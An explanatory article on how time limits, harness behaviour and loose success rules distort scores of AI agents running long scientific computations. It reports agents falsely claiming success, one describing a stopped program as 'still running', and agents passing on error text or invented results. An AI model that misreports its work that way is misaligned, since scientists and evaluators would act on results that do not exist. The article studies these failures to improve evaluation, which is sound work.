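# Time limits and success criteria in evaluating AI agents that run long computations

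## What does a score on a long computation measure?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, over many steps. The model alone only produces text, so separate software, called the harness, connects it to its tools. The harness passes the task to the model, then repeatedly runs the commands the model writes and returns their output to it, until the agent finishes or reaches a limit. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists thirty design decisions that go into a harness, including how to handle a slow command.

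Evaluators test an agent by giving it a task, usually several times, because the same model rarely works in exactly the same way twice. Each attempt is called a run. A grader, which can be a program, a person or another model, decides whether each run succeeded, and the score is the share of runs that did.

Agents now also start simulations, model training and data analyses that take anywhere from minutes to days. The evaluator has to decide how long to wait for these jobs and what to accept as success, and both decisions affect the score. For instance, Acharya, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant for catalysis research in *A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science* and counted a run as successful if it gave a "non-empty, non-refusal response" within ten minutes. An evaluator who waited an hour, or checked the numbers, could have given the same assistant a different score.

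### One request, four endings

Suppose a materials scientist asks an agent to compute the vacancy formation energy of copper, which is the energy it takes to leave one atomic site empty in an otherwise perfect crystal. The agent has to run the simulation on a cluster that several research groups share, then report the number. *ChatAtom* (Mohanty, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles such requests. One agent writes the input script for LAMMPS, a program for simulating atoms. After the user approves the script, another agent copies the files to the cluster and submits the job to the scheduler, the software that decides when each job runs. The scheduler returns a job identifier. The user can then ask about the job at any point, and when it finishes, the agent fetches the output files for analysis.

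When an agent runs a computation on a cluster, the job, the tool call that started it, the agent's final message, and the run as a whole end at different times. For a two-second calculation on a laptop, they end more or less together.

A tool call is the model's request to use one tool, and it ends when the harness returns a result to the model. In ChatAtom, the submission call can end when it returns the identifier, while the simulation may still be in the queue. *MatClaw* (2026) describes another materials agent, whose tools instead keep the call open while the cluster works. Many harnesses also set a tool-call limit, after which they stop waiting for a single command, but the command may keep running. In Joshi's own harness, a command with a three-second limit was reported as timed out, yet it ran to completion and held up the agent for 45 seconds. An agent that assumes a timed-out command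 has stopped might submit the same simulation twice, or report a failure minutes before the result arrives.

An agent may send its final message before the job is done, and some tasks are designed that way. In *Descriptive Dispatch of Computational Work* (2026), the agent has to submit a job, check from the log that it has run for at least ten seconds, and return a receipt with a valid job identifier. This is a reasonable test of submitting jobs, but a scientist who asked for an energy would get only the receipt.

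The run ends when the agent stops on its own or when the run reaches the run limit, the maximum wall-clock time the evaluator allows for the whole run. A run that the harness stops at the limit is a timed-out run. It can still earn points, though it may have no final message. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark with a five-hour run limit, the grader marks whatever files a stopped agent has left in its output folder. Runs that reached the limit, 3.8% of the total, averaged 20.7 points out of 100, compared with 33.2 for the rest. A job already on a remote cluster may continue after the run ends and produce a usable copper energy, but nobody collects the result.

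### The message and the outcome

A grader can check the agent's final message or the state of the environment when the run ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, uses the word "outcome" only for the latter. In its example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the copper case, the message is a sentence with a number in it, and the outcome is the set of logs and output files on the cluster, which someone could use to check whether the number came from a simulation.

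Judging an agent by the outcome is usually safer, but it can also go wrong. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the agent should recognise this and decline. An agent that returned only empty responses passed those tasks and scored 38% on the airline tasks overall, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues class this as a failure of "task validity", which requires that an agent can pass a task only if it has the skill the task is meant to test. Their other condition, "outcome validity", requires that a pass from the grader means the agent succeeded. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, does not meet this condition, because an incorrect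 patch can still pass its tests.

The opposite mismatch, good work without a proper ending, occurs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its graders inspect the state that a timed-out agent left, and *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that 11.8% of the timed-out runs they graded pass. For this reason, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, record both whether each run ended normally and gave the grader something to evaluate, and how well it did the task.

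A simulation job can also finish and leave all the right files but compute the wrong thing. Mohanty and colleagues asked six models, three times each, to write the LAMMPS script for the copper vacancy energy directly, without the reviewing steps that ChatAtom adds. Of the 18 scripts, 15 ran to completion, but only 8 gave a value within 1% of the published reference, 1.27225 electronvolts. The calculation compares the energy of the crystal before and after the vacancy appears, and all seven wrong scripts had stored the "before" energy as an expression instead of a value. LAMMPS therefore recalculated it after the atom was gone, and the script compared the damaged crystal with itself. If the grader checks only whether the script ran, these seven runs are false successes, meaning that they count as successful although the task was not done correctly.

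The same group of models also computed the spacing of atoms in aluminium, and every script that finished gave the right answer. Counting every finished script as a success was therefore always correct for this quantity, but wrong for almost half of the finished scripts for another. How much a success rule can mislead depends on the task as much as on the rule.

### Two errors in one number

A little notation keeps the time limit and the success rule apart. For any run, let

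- T be the time at which the run delivers its answer (infinite if it never does),
- A mean that the rule accepts the answer,
- C mean that the answer is correct,
- L be the run limit, and
- D be the time that a real user would allow.

The evaluator picks L, often with an eye on the bill for hundreds of runs. D belongs to the user. A scientist who starts the copper job before going home has a D of twelve hours or so, and one who needs the number during a meeting has a D of minutes. Writing P for the probability that something holds for a run picked at random, the two quantities are:

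Score = P(A and T ≤ L)

Quantity wanted = P(C and T ≤ D)

Some runs satisfy both conditions. They add the same amount to both lines, so they drop out when one subtracts the second line from the first. What remains is

Score − quantity wanted = (share of runs wrongly counted as successes) − (share of real successes that the score misses)

The first share includes wrong answers that the rule accepts and, if the harness's time limit L is longer than the user's deadline D, correct answers that arrive too late for the user. The second share includes correct answers that the rule rejects and, if L is shorter than D, correct answers that would have arrived in time for the user but after the harness had stopped the run.

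If we ignore time, a grader that accepts every completed copper script gives a score of 15 out of 18, or 83%. The correct rate, meaning the share of all runs whose result is right by an independent check, is 8 out of 18, or 44%. The 39-point difference comes entirely from accepting wrong results. The grader rejects only scripts that crash, and those return no value that could be correct.

With a time limit, both errors can occur together and hide each other. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs on the copper task, the scientist would wait an hour, the evaluator waits ten minutes, and the rule accepts any message that contains an energy.

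| What the agent would deliver | Runs | Counted in the score | Useful to the scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right energy within 10 minutes | 40 | yes | yes |
| Wrong energy within 10 minutes | 15 | yes | no |
| Right energy between 10 and 60 minutes | 15 | no | yes |
| Wrong energy between 10 and 60 minutes | 10 | no | no |
| Nothing within the hour | 20 | no | no |

The score is 55%, the same as the quantity wanted, but the evaluation has misclassified 30 of the 100 runs. If the evaluator decides that ten minutes is too short and extends the limit to an hour under the same rule, the score rises to 80%. Keeping the ten-minute limit and checking the energies instead lowers it to 40%. Each change is an improvement, but either one alone moves the score further from the true value. A plausible score is therefore poor evidence that the limit and the rule are sound, and the evaluator has to estimate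 the two errors separately.

Grading errors can cancel in the same way, even without a time limit. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works this out for a language model that marks answers as right or wrong. If the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the errors cancel when 75% of the answers are right, since 30% of 25 and 10% of 75 are both 7.5. The score is too high when fewer than 75% are right and too low when more are. The errors also shrink the differences between agents. An agent that is right 50% of the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, so a true difference of 40 points shows up as 24.

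In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language model judged whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. Its 8 false positives and 16 false negatives together moved the measured rate by only four percentage points.

Lee and colleagues also give a correction for grader errors. If p is the raw score, s the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and r the share of wrong answers that it rejects, the estimated true accuracy is (p + r − 1) / (s + r − 1). Evaluators can estimate s and r by having people label a sample of answers. The correction accounts for the gap between A and C but not the gap between L and D, because a run that the harness stopped at ten minutes has no final answer to label.

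All these probabilities depend on the whole system and its circumstances, not only on the agent's skill. On a shared cluster, T includes the time the job waits in the queue behind other people's work. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, found that changing the harness alone shifted scores on a coding benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Infrastructure failures, in which the test equipment or a service provider spoils a run, can also affect scores. In an experiment on companies that serve models, Epoch AI deliberately scored provider errors as failed answers, and the affected providers' scores fell substantially.

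### Does the limit only cut runs off?

The table of 100 runs includes what 25 runs would have delivered between ten minutes and an hour, but the harness stopped those runs at ten minutes, so nobody observed these results. Filling in those rows requires assuming that the limit only cuts runs off, and that until then the agent works just as it would have with more time. In the notation above, the assumption is that changing L does not change the probabilities of T, A and C.

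This assumption is convenient because an evaluator who has recorded one set of long runs can then work out the score at any shorter limit by counting the correct answers that had already arrived. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a study of agents on reasoning problems, does this with 17 lower time caps of up to 9,300 seconds, and treats a correct answer that came after the cap as a failure. The result accurately describes how the recorded runs would rank under each cap. Testing is needed to find out whether new runs under a ten-minute limit would come out the same way.

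A stated deadline, meaning a limit that the evaluator has told the agent about, may affect even runs that never come near it. The agent could pick a smaller crystal for the copper simulation, or skip the second calculation that would have exposed the mistake in the first, and T and C would both change. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave agents 4 to 18 hours for engineering tasks, and 91% of the runs ended with the agent's own final submission. In further runs with different limits, they found that the time allowed can change how well an agent performs even when the agent finishes before the limit.

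## What counts as success under a "non-empty, non-refusal" rule?

Acharya and colleagues published enough detail about their catalysis assistant for readers to work out how a loose success rule affects a score. They built the assistant at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for researchers who study how catalysts degrade. A language model, called the supervisor, assigns each user request to one of six sub-agents. For example, one sub-agent searches the literature, and another simulates how the metal particles in a catalyst grow at a given temperature.

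To test the assistant, Acharya and colleagues had two other models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, write 20 requests for each sub-agent. A typical one asks for recent articles on platinum catalysts for carbon monoxide oxidation, with a brief summary and citations. A script sent all 120 requests to the assistant, with nobody available to clarify them. The response rule requires a non-empty, non-refusal response within ten minutes, and the response rate is the share of runs that satisfy it. They also recorded whether the supervisor had picked the intended sub-agent.

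| Intended sub-agent (20 requests each) | Correctly routed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 15 | 19 |
| Data Analysis | 18 | 18 |
| Segmentation (tracks particles in images and videos) | 18 | 20 |
| Uncertainty Quantification (suggests experiments) | 18 | 20 |
| Hypothesis Generation | 19 | 20 |
| Literature Review | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 108 (90%) | 117 (97.5%) |

### What the 97.5% includes

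All three failures were timeouts. No run failed because of an empty response or a refusal, so the 97.5% success rate is just the share of runs that produced some response within ten minutes.

The supervisor sent 12 of the 120 requests to the wrong sub-agent or to none. Between 9 and 12 of these misrouted runs still counted as successes, depending on how many of the three timed-out runs were among them. So between 105 and 108 runs (87.5% to 90%) were both successful and correctly routed.

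The way Acharya and colleagues measured routing suggests that the number is at the upper end. They added an instruction to every request asking the assistant to name the sub-agents and tools it had used, then read the routing from its reply. A timed-out run gives no reply, so without other evidence of routing, they could not have marked any of the three timeouts as correctly routed, and the number would be exactly 108. The Data Analysis row, with two timeouts and two routing errors, fits this explanation.

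Asking the assistant which tool it used is a weak way to measure routing, because a model can name a tool it never called. *Deterministic metrics*, part of the manual for the testing tool Promptfoo, describes a check that instead looks for the expected tool in the recorded steps of the run.

A routing error does not always spoil the result. One request was for particle-size statistics from the user's tracking results, and the supervisor chose Data Analysis when the test expected Segmentation. Data Analysis may well have produced something useful. Other cases are harder to defend. The supervisor passed a couple of the Simulation requests to no sub-agent. Only one Simulation run timed out, so at least one of these requests counted as a success although no sub-agent received it. Acharya and colleagues also noticed two hallucinations, one on a Simulation request and one on a Hypothesis Generation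 request. Both responses counted as successes, since the only failures were runs that timed out.

The rule can also count a long computation as a success before it produces a result. The Simulation, Segmentation and Uncertainty Quantification sub-agents send their heavy computations to a cloud batch system, and the Segmentation sub-agent has a tool that checks a job's status without waiting for the job to finish. An agent that submits a job and replies only that it is running has satisfied the rule.

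Acharya and colleagues do not report how often a run ended this way, and the timeouts are only weak evidence. The three sub-agents that use the batch system had one timeout in 60 runs, while Data Analysis, which runs short Python scripts, had two in 20. The batch sub-agents may have timed out so rarely because they often replied before their jobs had finished, or because the jobs were quick. The simulation, at least, only has to evaluate a model that the researchers had already trained.

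### ChemBench and the missing answers

Acharya and colleagues also tested the same assistant on ChemBench, a set of chemistry questions with known answers. They reported both a success rate, which again counts answers whether or not they are right, and a correctness rate. The assistant answered 2,521 of 2,786 questions, or 90.5%. They put its correctness at 61%, compared with 64% for OpenAI's o1, the best of the 31 models they compared it with.

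The 61% correctness figure could be a share of all the questions or only of those the assistant answered. In General Chemistry, the assistant answered 87.2% of the questions and was correct on 93%, but it can't have answered more questions correctly than it answered. Unless the table contains a misprint, the 93% must be a share of the answered questions, so the assistant got 0.872 × 0.93, or 81%, of all General Chemistry questions right. In the other eight topics, the correctness figure is lower than the success figure, which is consistent with either reading. If the overall figure is also a share of the answered questions, the assistant correctly answered 0.905 × 0.61, or about 55%, of all the questions.

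Counting missing answers as wrong lowers the assistant's score by six points, twice the gap between GPT-4o and o1. If the other models' published scores were calculated this way, the assistant is nine points behind o1 rather than three. It is also behind GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which scored 61% according to *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025).

The assistant also loses both of its first places when all questions are counted. Its General Chemistry score falls from 93%, which had tied with another model, to 81%. Its Organic Chemistry score falls from 85%, which had led by three points, to 78%. There may also be a smaller mismatch, because *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* describes ChemBench as having 2,634 questions, about 150 fewer than Acharya and colleagues used.

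For a chemist choosing an assistant, 55% is the better guide, because a missing answer is no help. The 61% measures how reliable the system's answers are when it gives one. Neither figure shows how the system would score if it always answered. If it had also answered the other 265 questions, its score over the whole set would have been between 55%, clearly below o1, if all 265 answers were wrong, and 65%, level with o1, if all were right.

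The reason answers are missing also matters. Acharya and colleagues trace five errors to the model provider's content filter, an infrastructure failure, but do not explain the other missing answers.

### What the rule gets wrong

ChemBench has an answer key, so readers can at least work out the share of correct answers. Most requests to a research assistant don't have one, which leaves the response rule as the only measure of success. The table below lists seven ways a run could end after a request to simulate particle growth for which that measure would be misleading.

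| How the run ends | Under the response rule | What the user has |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives a wrong or invented particle size | success | a misleading number |
| The agent replies that it has submitted the job | success | no result yet |
| The agent asks which temperature to use | success | a question |
| The agent passes on an error message as its answer | success | no result |
| The agent rightly explains that it has no tool for this catalyst | failure, if the grader treats this as a refusal | accurate information |
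| The agent saves the correct output files but sends no final message | failure | the result |
| The agent gives the correct size after twelve minutes | failure | the result, two minutes late |

An invented answer is the most serious of these because it can look exactly like a good one. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a grader that sees only the output can hardly tell faithful work from fabricated work. For each of its 300 tasks, it therefore records the agent's steps, the logs of the services the agent used, and a snapshot of the environment after the run. An ordinary model judge missed 44% of the safety violations and 13% of the robustness failures that the full method found. Those figures concern broken rules and recovery from tool errors, so they are only indirect evidence about invented results.

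Error text passes the rule because an agent can keep writing after its tools fail. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office email, distinguishes between using a tool, producing an answer and completing the task. Its agents sometimes answered after a tool returned an error, and some passed without calling any tool. Acharya and colleagues mention "error masking in multiple places" between the two halves of their software, though they do not connect it with the test results.

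Clarifying questions are more of a judgement call. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a language-model study that sorted thousands of responses, labels a reply that only asks for missing information as "ambiguous", neither a refusal nor an answer. The "non-empty, non-refusal" rule has no such category, so the question passes. In a real conversation, a question may be the best reply. On the tasks with a simulated user in Ye and colleagues' suite, the quality of the agent's questions correlated strongly with success (r = 0.87), while the length of the conversation barely correlated with it (r = 0.07). But in a scripted test like the one at Pacific Northwest, nobody answers the question, so the run ends without a simulation.

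The rule can also fail an agent that responds correctly. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) built tasks that an agent cannot complete. They recorded successful runs by several agent systems, identified the tools that all of them had relied on, and removed those tools. The correct response is then to notice the problem and stop. If the grader treats that as a refusal, the agent that stops fails and an agent that makes up a result passes.

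Agents complete tasks without sending a final message often enough to matter. In *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of harnesses for coding agents, the software stopped each agent after 1,200 seconds and tested whatever code it had left. Of the 81 runs that reached the limit, 22 passed. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, records whether the agent says at the end that it has succeeded. Claude Opus completed four tasks in two set-ups but hit a limit before it could say so. A rule that requires a final message would give no credit for this work.

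### How graders recognise a refusal

Acharya and colleagues do not say how they identified refusals. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing chatbots for safety, lists the usual options: search for typical phrases, use a classifier trained on examples of refusals, or ask a language model to judge.

Of the ways to detect a refusal, phrase search takes the least computation. Future AGI's *Is Refusal*, a manual page, describes a check that converts the response to lower case and searches it for a fixed list of phrases, including "I cannot", "I'm unable to" and "as an AI". Empty text also counts as a refusal. The page warns that the check misses refusals in unfamiliar wording. The check can also mistake an answer for a refusal, especially in science, where a careful and complete answer may include "I cannot rule out a second phase".

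A trained classifier can recognise more refusals than a fixed list can, but *Measuring What Matters* cautions that the available classifiers learned from general data and may miss the way a particular application refuses. A model judge is more flexible still, but someone has to decide what it should look for. Strands Agents' *Refusal Evaluator*, which is a model judge, treats a response as a refusal if it declines the request outright, or if it gives reasons for rejecting the request and suggests another topic. An irrelevant response that does not openly decline is not a refusal, so an agent that answers a simulation request with a literature review would pass under the response rule.

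The definitions of refusal disagree most about honest reports that something cannot be done, which are the most important case for research agents. The written guidelines for human annotators in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) do not count a response as a refusal if it calls the request impossible. Future AGI's list counts the same response as a refusal if it contains "I'm unable to". An agent that correctly stops because it lacks a tool could pass one check and fail the other.

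Under the first definition, the agent that is right about the missing tool passes, but an agent that declared every task impossible would also score 100%. To tell the two apart, the grader has to know which tasks are possible, and the response rule was meant to work without that information.

"Refusal" can mean declining a request because the model cannot fulfil it or because it should not. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) divides these two kinds of refusal into 13 categories. Human annotators all chose the same category in only 27% of cases, and they often disagreed because the model had given no clear reason for refusing.

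Safety refusals and "cannot" refusals also seem to differ inside the models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers suppressed an internal signal linked to safety refusals in Google's Gemma 2. On several sets of harmful or sensitive requests it had previously refused, the model then refused at most 15%. It still refused 34% to 45% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as if it were a person. Most refusals to simulate a catalyst would be "cannot" refusals, so a detector that works well on dangerous requests may work less well on them.

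Automatic judges usually agree with human labels. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, uses a small Llama model as its judge, which was right on 88% of a human-labelled sample. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, an automatic panel that decides by a two-thirds majority agreed with most of the human annotators on 45 of 50 responses. In each of the other five, the panel classified the response as a refusal and the annotators voted two to one that it was not, so these were hard cases.

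False alarms like these distort the response rate most when real refusals are rare. Suppose an agent returns a non-empty response to each of 100 requests, 5 of those responses are refusals, and the detector is right 88% of the time on both refusals and non-refusals. It will miss about one refusal, but it will reject 11 of the 95 proper responses. The measured response rate will be about 84% when it should be 95%. An evaluator can find this error with fairly little effort by reading the responses that the detector rejected.

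### Why "non-empty" is there at all

Zhu and colleagues show why the non-empty condition is needed. An agent that gave only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, where the grader compares the database at the end of a run with the correct one. For an impossible task, the correct database is the original one, so an agent that does nothing passes. Such tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set, so the do-nothing agent's score depends entirely on how many the designers included. Zhu and colleagues found a similar flaw in WebArena, a test of agents that use websites. The correct answer to some of its tasks is "N/A", and its model judge accepted an empty reply to them.

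A "non-empty" condition would rule out both of these agents, but not an agent that replied "OK" to every customer. That agent would also leave the τ-bench database unchanged and pass the same impossible tasks. τ-bench grades a few other tasks by searching the response for text from the database, so an agent that prints the entire database passes them and also satisfies the non-empty condition.

A do-nothing agent is still useful as a baseline, and Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark designers includes reporting suitable baselines next to the results. At Pacific Northwest, a program that returned nothing would score zero, but one that instantly replied "I have processed your request" would score 120 out of 120, three more than the real assistant. If it also claimed every time to have used the Simulation sub-agent, it would get 20 of the 120 routings right, because the evaluators read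 the routing from the reply.

The routing column therefore does distinguish the assistant from a trivial program, by 108 to 20. The success column does not.

### When the rule is good enough

The response rule is still useful. It takes almost no effort to apply and needs no reference answer. This is especially helpful for requests such as those for the Hypothesis Generation sub-agent, which have no single right answer and would otherwise need an expert to read every response. A team can run the check after each software update, and even someone who knows no chemistry can tell that something has broken if the response rate suddenly drops from 97% to 60%.

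The response rate also sets an upper bound on the correct rate at the same run limit, as long as every correct answer comes with a message that the rule accepts. An assistant that responds to 60% of requests in time is right on at most 60% of them. A high response rate does not show that the answers are correct. The upper bound fails when the rule rejects good work, such as finished files without a message, so it suits question answering better than tasks whose product is a file.

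Software companies offer similar checks under more modest names. Microsoft's *Grader* documentation describes two ways to check "session health". The "completed" check requires some output, no error events in the record of the run, and at least one finished turn by the agent, while "exit-success" requires only some output. The "completed" check would fail an agent that wrote a confident answer after a recorded error, which the response rule lets through. It would also fail an agent that recovered from an error and finished the job properly. Neither check can detect a wrong number or a job that is still waiting in a queue.

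Acharya and colleagues had this kind of limited purpose. They had been adding new simulation models to the assistant and wanted to know whether the supervisor still called the right tools. They write of the 120 requests, "We are not testing whether the copilot correctly completed the task". For that purpose, the 90% routing figure is the main result, and the error analysis was also useful. For example, it showed that the word "job" in a request probably confused the supervisor, because three of the sub-agents submit jobs.

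They also ran a small test with a much better definition of success. Four catalysis experts each described a task from their own work and defined a successful outcome. The experts reported that the assistant completed all but one of the tasks. In that one, the supervisor failed to reach the Hypothesis Generation sub-agent, which produced the desired result when the user selected it by hand. Four experts are too few to estimate a success rate, but success here means that someone who knew the subject got what they had asked for.

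The paper's abstract does not distinguish between these purposes. It reports that the system can "successfully complete the assigned task 97.5% of the time" on synthetic tasks and 91% of the time on "real-world tasks". The 91% is the ChemBench response rate. Someone who reads only the abstract will take both numbers for rates of correct answers. The correct rate on ChemBench, where the answers are known, was probably about 55%. Nobody has published a correct rate for the 120 catalysis requests.

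## What happens when a computation outlasts the agent's time limits?

Several time limits apply to a slow job, meaning a simulation, training run or analysis that takes longer than an ordinary tool call. The ten-minute run limit that Acharya and colleagues used is one example. The cluster limits how long the job may run, the harness limits how long it waits for each command, and the grader may have a limit as well. Depending on which limit expires, the agent may receive a clear message, a misleading one or none.

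### The limits from the inside out

The innermost limit is on the job itself. Whoever submits a job to a shared cluster sets the longest time it may run. *TSAgent* (2026) describes an agent for studying chemical reactions that gives each job 16 hours by default. According to the University of Manchester's guide for cluster users, *Short Jobs and Time Limits (Slurm)*, the scheduler signals the program to stop when the time is up, and kills it thirty seconds later if it is still running. Some programs use the warning to save their state so that another job can continue from there. Most just exit, and may leave an output file incomplete, empty or corrupt.

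An agent won't know that its job was stopped for exceeding the time limit unless it checks. Eindhoven University of Technology tells its users to check the job's state, which will be "TIMEOUT", and the log, which will record a cancellation "DUE TO TIME LIMIT". An agent that only checks whether the output file exists could mistake a partial file for a finished one.

A job may also have to queue before it starts, and its state is "PENDING" until then (Tel Aviv University, *Job States*). In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study of an agent that designed and trained neural networks, the queue was often the longest part of an experiment. Time in the queue counts toward the run limit but not the cluster's limit, so a ten-minute run can end before a five-minute job has even started.

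In *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on wind simulations for city planning. Their harness limits each tool call, waiting at most 300 seconds for a foreground command. After that, the agent gets some kind of result even if the simulation has not finished.

Joshi defines a turn as everything between the message that starts the work and the moment the harness returns control. A harness can limit the number of steps in a turn, where a step is one request to the model plus the tool calls that follow. Joshi's harness stops after about 100 steps and Qu and colleagues' after 150. The harness then sends the model no more requests, so the agent cannot react. A basic agent used up all 150 steps on 8 of the 30 wind tasks.

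The run limit usually ends a run just as abruptly. Qu and colleagues allow five hours plus twice the time the solver has needed in the past. *MorpheusAI* (2026), a study of agents that build models of living tissue, gives the agent more warning. The agent has four hours and can check at any time how much is left. No simulation may take more than an hour, and the software blocks new ones in the last ten minutes so that the agent can inspect its outputs and finish. Only 4 of 225 runs with GPT-6.1 Sol reached the four-hour limit, and none of 375 with GPT-6 Luna did.

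Grading also takes time. Qu and colleagues' grader has 900 seconds, in addition to the agent's time limit, to recompute results from the raw simulation output.

| What runs out | What the agent can observe |
|---|---|
| Cluster's limit for the job | The job's state and log, and perhaps a partial output file, if it looks |
| Time spent in the queue | A pending job and no output |
| Tool-call limit | A result from the harness, which may or may not reveal that the command is still running |
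| Turn limit | Nothing, unless the harness has been counting down the steps |
| Run limit | Nothing, unless the harness shows the remaining time |
| Grader's limit | Nothing, because the run is over |

These limits do not always fit inside one another. Qu and colleagues' harness also waits up to 600 seconds for each reply from the model and retries up to three times, so one unanswered request can take 40 minutes. In a ten-minute run, the first attempt would use all the time.

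### What eight harnesses do with a slow command

When a command reaches the tool-call limit, a harness can kill it or let it continue in the background. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) launched commands through eight widely used harnesses on Linux and recorded what each harness did.

| Harness | Limit | What happens to the command |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 120 seconds | continues in the background |
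| Codex CLI | 10 seconds | the tool returns control to the agent |
| Gemini CLI | 300 seconds idle | the harness signals it to stop |
| OpenCode | 120 seconds | the harness signals it to stop |
| mini-SWE-agent | 30 seconds | the harness kills it at once |
| Goose | none | continues |
| Aider | none | continues |
| Terminus 2 | none | continues |

The same simulation could therefore finish under Claude Code but be stopped after thirty seconds under mini-SWE-agent. Gemini CLI's limit counts time without output, so it could stop a solver that computes for ten minutes between lines of its log. The limits are also adjustable, so two evaluations with the same harness may have different tool-call limits. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, for example, includes a configuration that raises the command limit to five minutes.

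Terminus 2 has no limit because it types the agent's commands into a terminal and reads the screen after a delay that the agent chooses. The agent then has to work out whether the command has finished, and the instructions in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) warn that an unchanged screen does not show whether it has. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes a Terminus 2 agent whose terminal got stuck for 82 minutes. The agent first thought that its script was still running, then tried to cancel it, then suspected that the terminal was waiting for input. In two other runs, with Claude Code, the agent tried to stop a script by searching the running processes for its name. The command that had started the agent included the task prompt, which also contained that name, so the agent killed its own process.

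Moving a command to the background does not guarantee that it finishes. Yang and colleagues started a 150-second test program in the background from a Claude Code sub-agent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task. The harness killed the program without notice after 2 to 6 seconds, when the sub-agent returned. In a test of Codex CLI on Windows with no user present, a 100-second program stopped after 10 to 14 seconds, but the agent reported that the program was "still running".

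Yang and colleagues examined three months of logs from six developers at a software company to see how often such problems come up in ordinary work. The harness ended only 81 of 52,953 shell calls at a time limit, or about one in 650. Twenty-seven of those calls were loops that the agent had written to wait for unfinished work, such as a software build or the output of a background task. The agents also issued 2,910 commands that only checked whether a process was still running, about 36 for every call that hit a limit.

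The number of timeouts is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent waits. These data also come from developers who maintain a web product, with a person present, and scientific agents probably wait more. On Terminal-Bench, 6% of the calls agents made through the kind of terminal Terminus 2 uses had not returned when the harness checked, and 56% of the runs had at least one such call.

### A status of 0 without the work

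When a program ends, it returns a number called the exit status, and 0 conventionally means there was no error. Agents and harnesses rely heavily on this number, but it can mislead them when a job is slow. For example, the submission command of Slurm, a widely used scheduler, ends as soon as the scheduler accepts the job, so the agent may see a 0 when the job is still hours from starting.

A command can also return 0 without doing its work if it prompts for confirmation and gets no answer. Many programs prompt before they delete or overwrite something. Seven of the eight harnesses close a command's input when no terminal is attached, so a program that tries to read the answer reaches the end of the input and uses its default. If the default is to do nothing, the program may skip the action and still report no error. For example, the deletion command "rm -i" leaves the files in place and returns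 0.

Yang and colleagues collected 158 commands that prompt the user and checked afterwards whether each had done its work. When input was closed, 18 of 156 returned 0, the exit code for success, without doing the work, and another 12 went ahead without confirmation. When the commands ran in a terminal where nobody typed, 123 of 125 hung. For a simulation, a false success is probably worse than a hang. If a clean-up command leaves old output in place and the new job then fails, the agent may read the old numbers as new results.

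A lack of output is weak evidence that a command has a problem. A watchdog that ended commands after one second without output stopped 82 of 119 harmless ones, which included long computations. Yang and colleagues' own tool, Receipt, uses the operating system to check what each process is waiting for. It stopped none of the 119 and detected 85% of the commands that really were waiting for an answer.

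They then gave five language models 15 tasks in which a question blocked the required action, and ran each task three times per model. With closed input, the agents completed 153 of the 225 runs and falsely claimed success in 34. When Receipt told them about the waiting question, the agents completed 176 runs and falsely claimed success in 9. The models were old, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and newer models may recover better without help. Still, missing information caused some of the reporting that looks dishonest or careless.

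### Ways to wait

An agent can wait for a slow job in several ways, which differ in the resources they use and in how much can go wrong.

With blocking, the tool call stays open until the job ends. The agent cannot misread an unfinished job because it receives nothing before the result. However, it cannot do anything else while it waits, and the job has to fit inside the tool-call limit. With background execution, the call returns at once and the job continues. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes how a harness can do this for any tool. Many model interfaces require a response to every tool call before the conversation can continue, so the harness immediately returns a placeholder with the status "executing" and a job identifier. When the job finishes, the harness sends the result in a new message with the same identifier. Anthropic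 (2026) added something similar to Claude Code in November, for tools on external servers that run their calls as tasks.

If no such message will come, the agent has to poll, which means checking the job's status repeatedly. Checking a 25-minute job every five minutes takes five checks, and the agent learns of the result two and a half minutes late on average. More frequent checks shorten the delay but cost more, because each one is another request to the model. The agent can space out the checks by running a sleep command, which does nothing for a set time, but a ten-minute sleep will run into a two-minute tool-call limit.

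Agents do not always choose well between these methods. In *Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows*, Sochat and Milroy (2026) let agents subscribe to a notification when a job ended. The agents more often chose to sleep. They slept for longer as the experiment went on, and often overestimated how long they needed to wait. They also made many errors by reading the log too early and concluding that a job had failed when it only needed more time.

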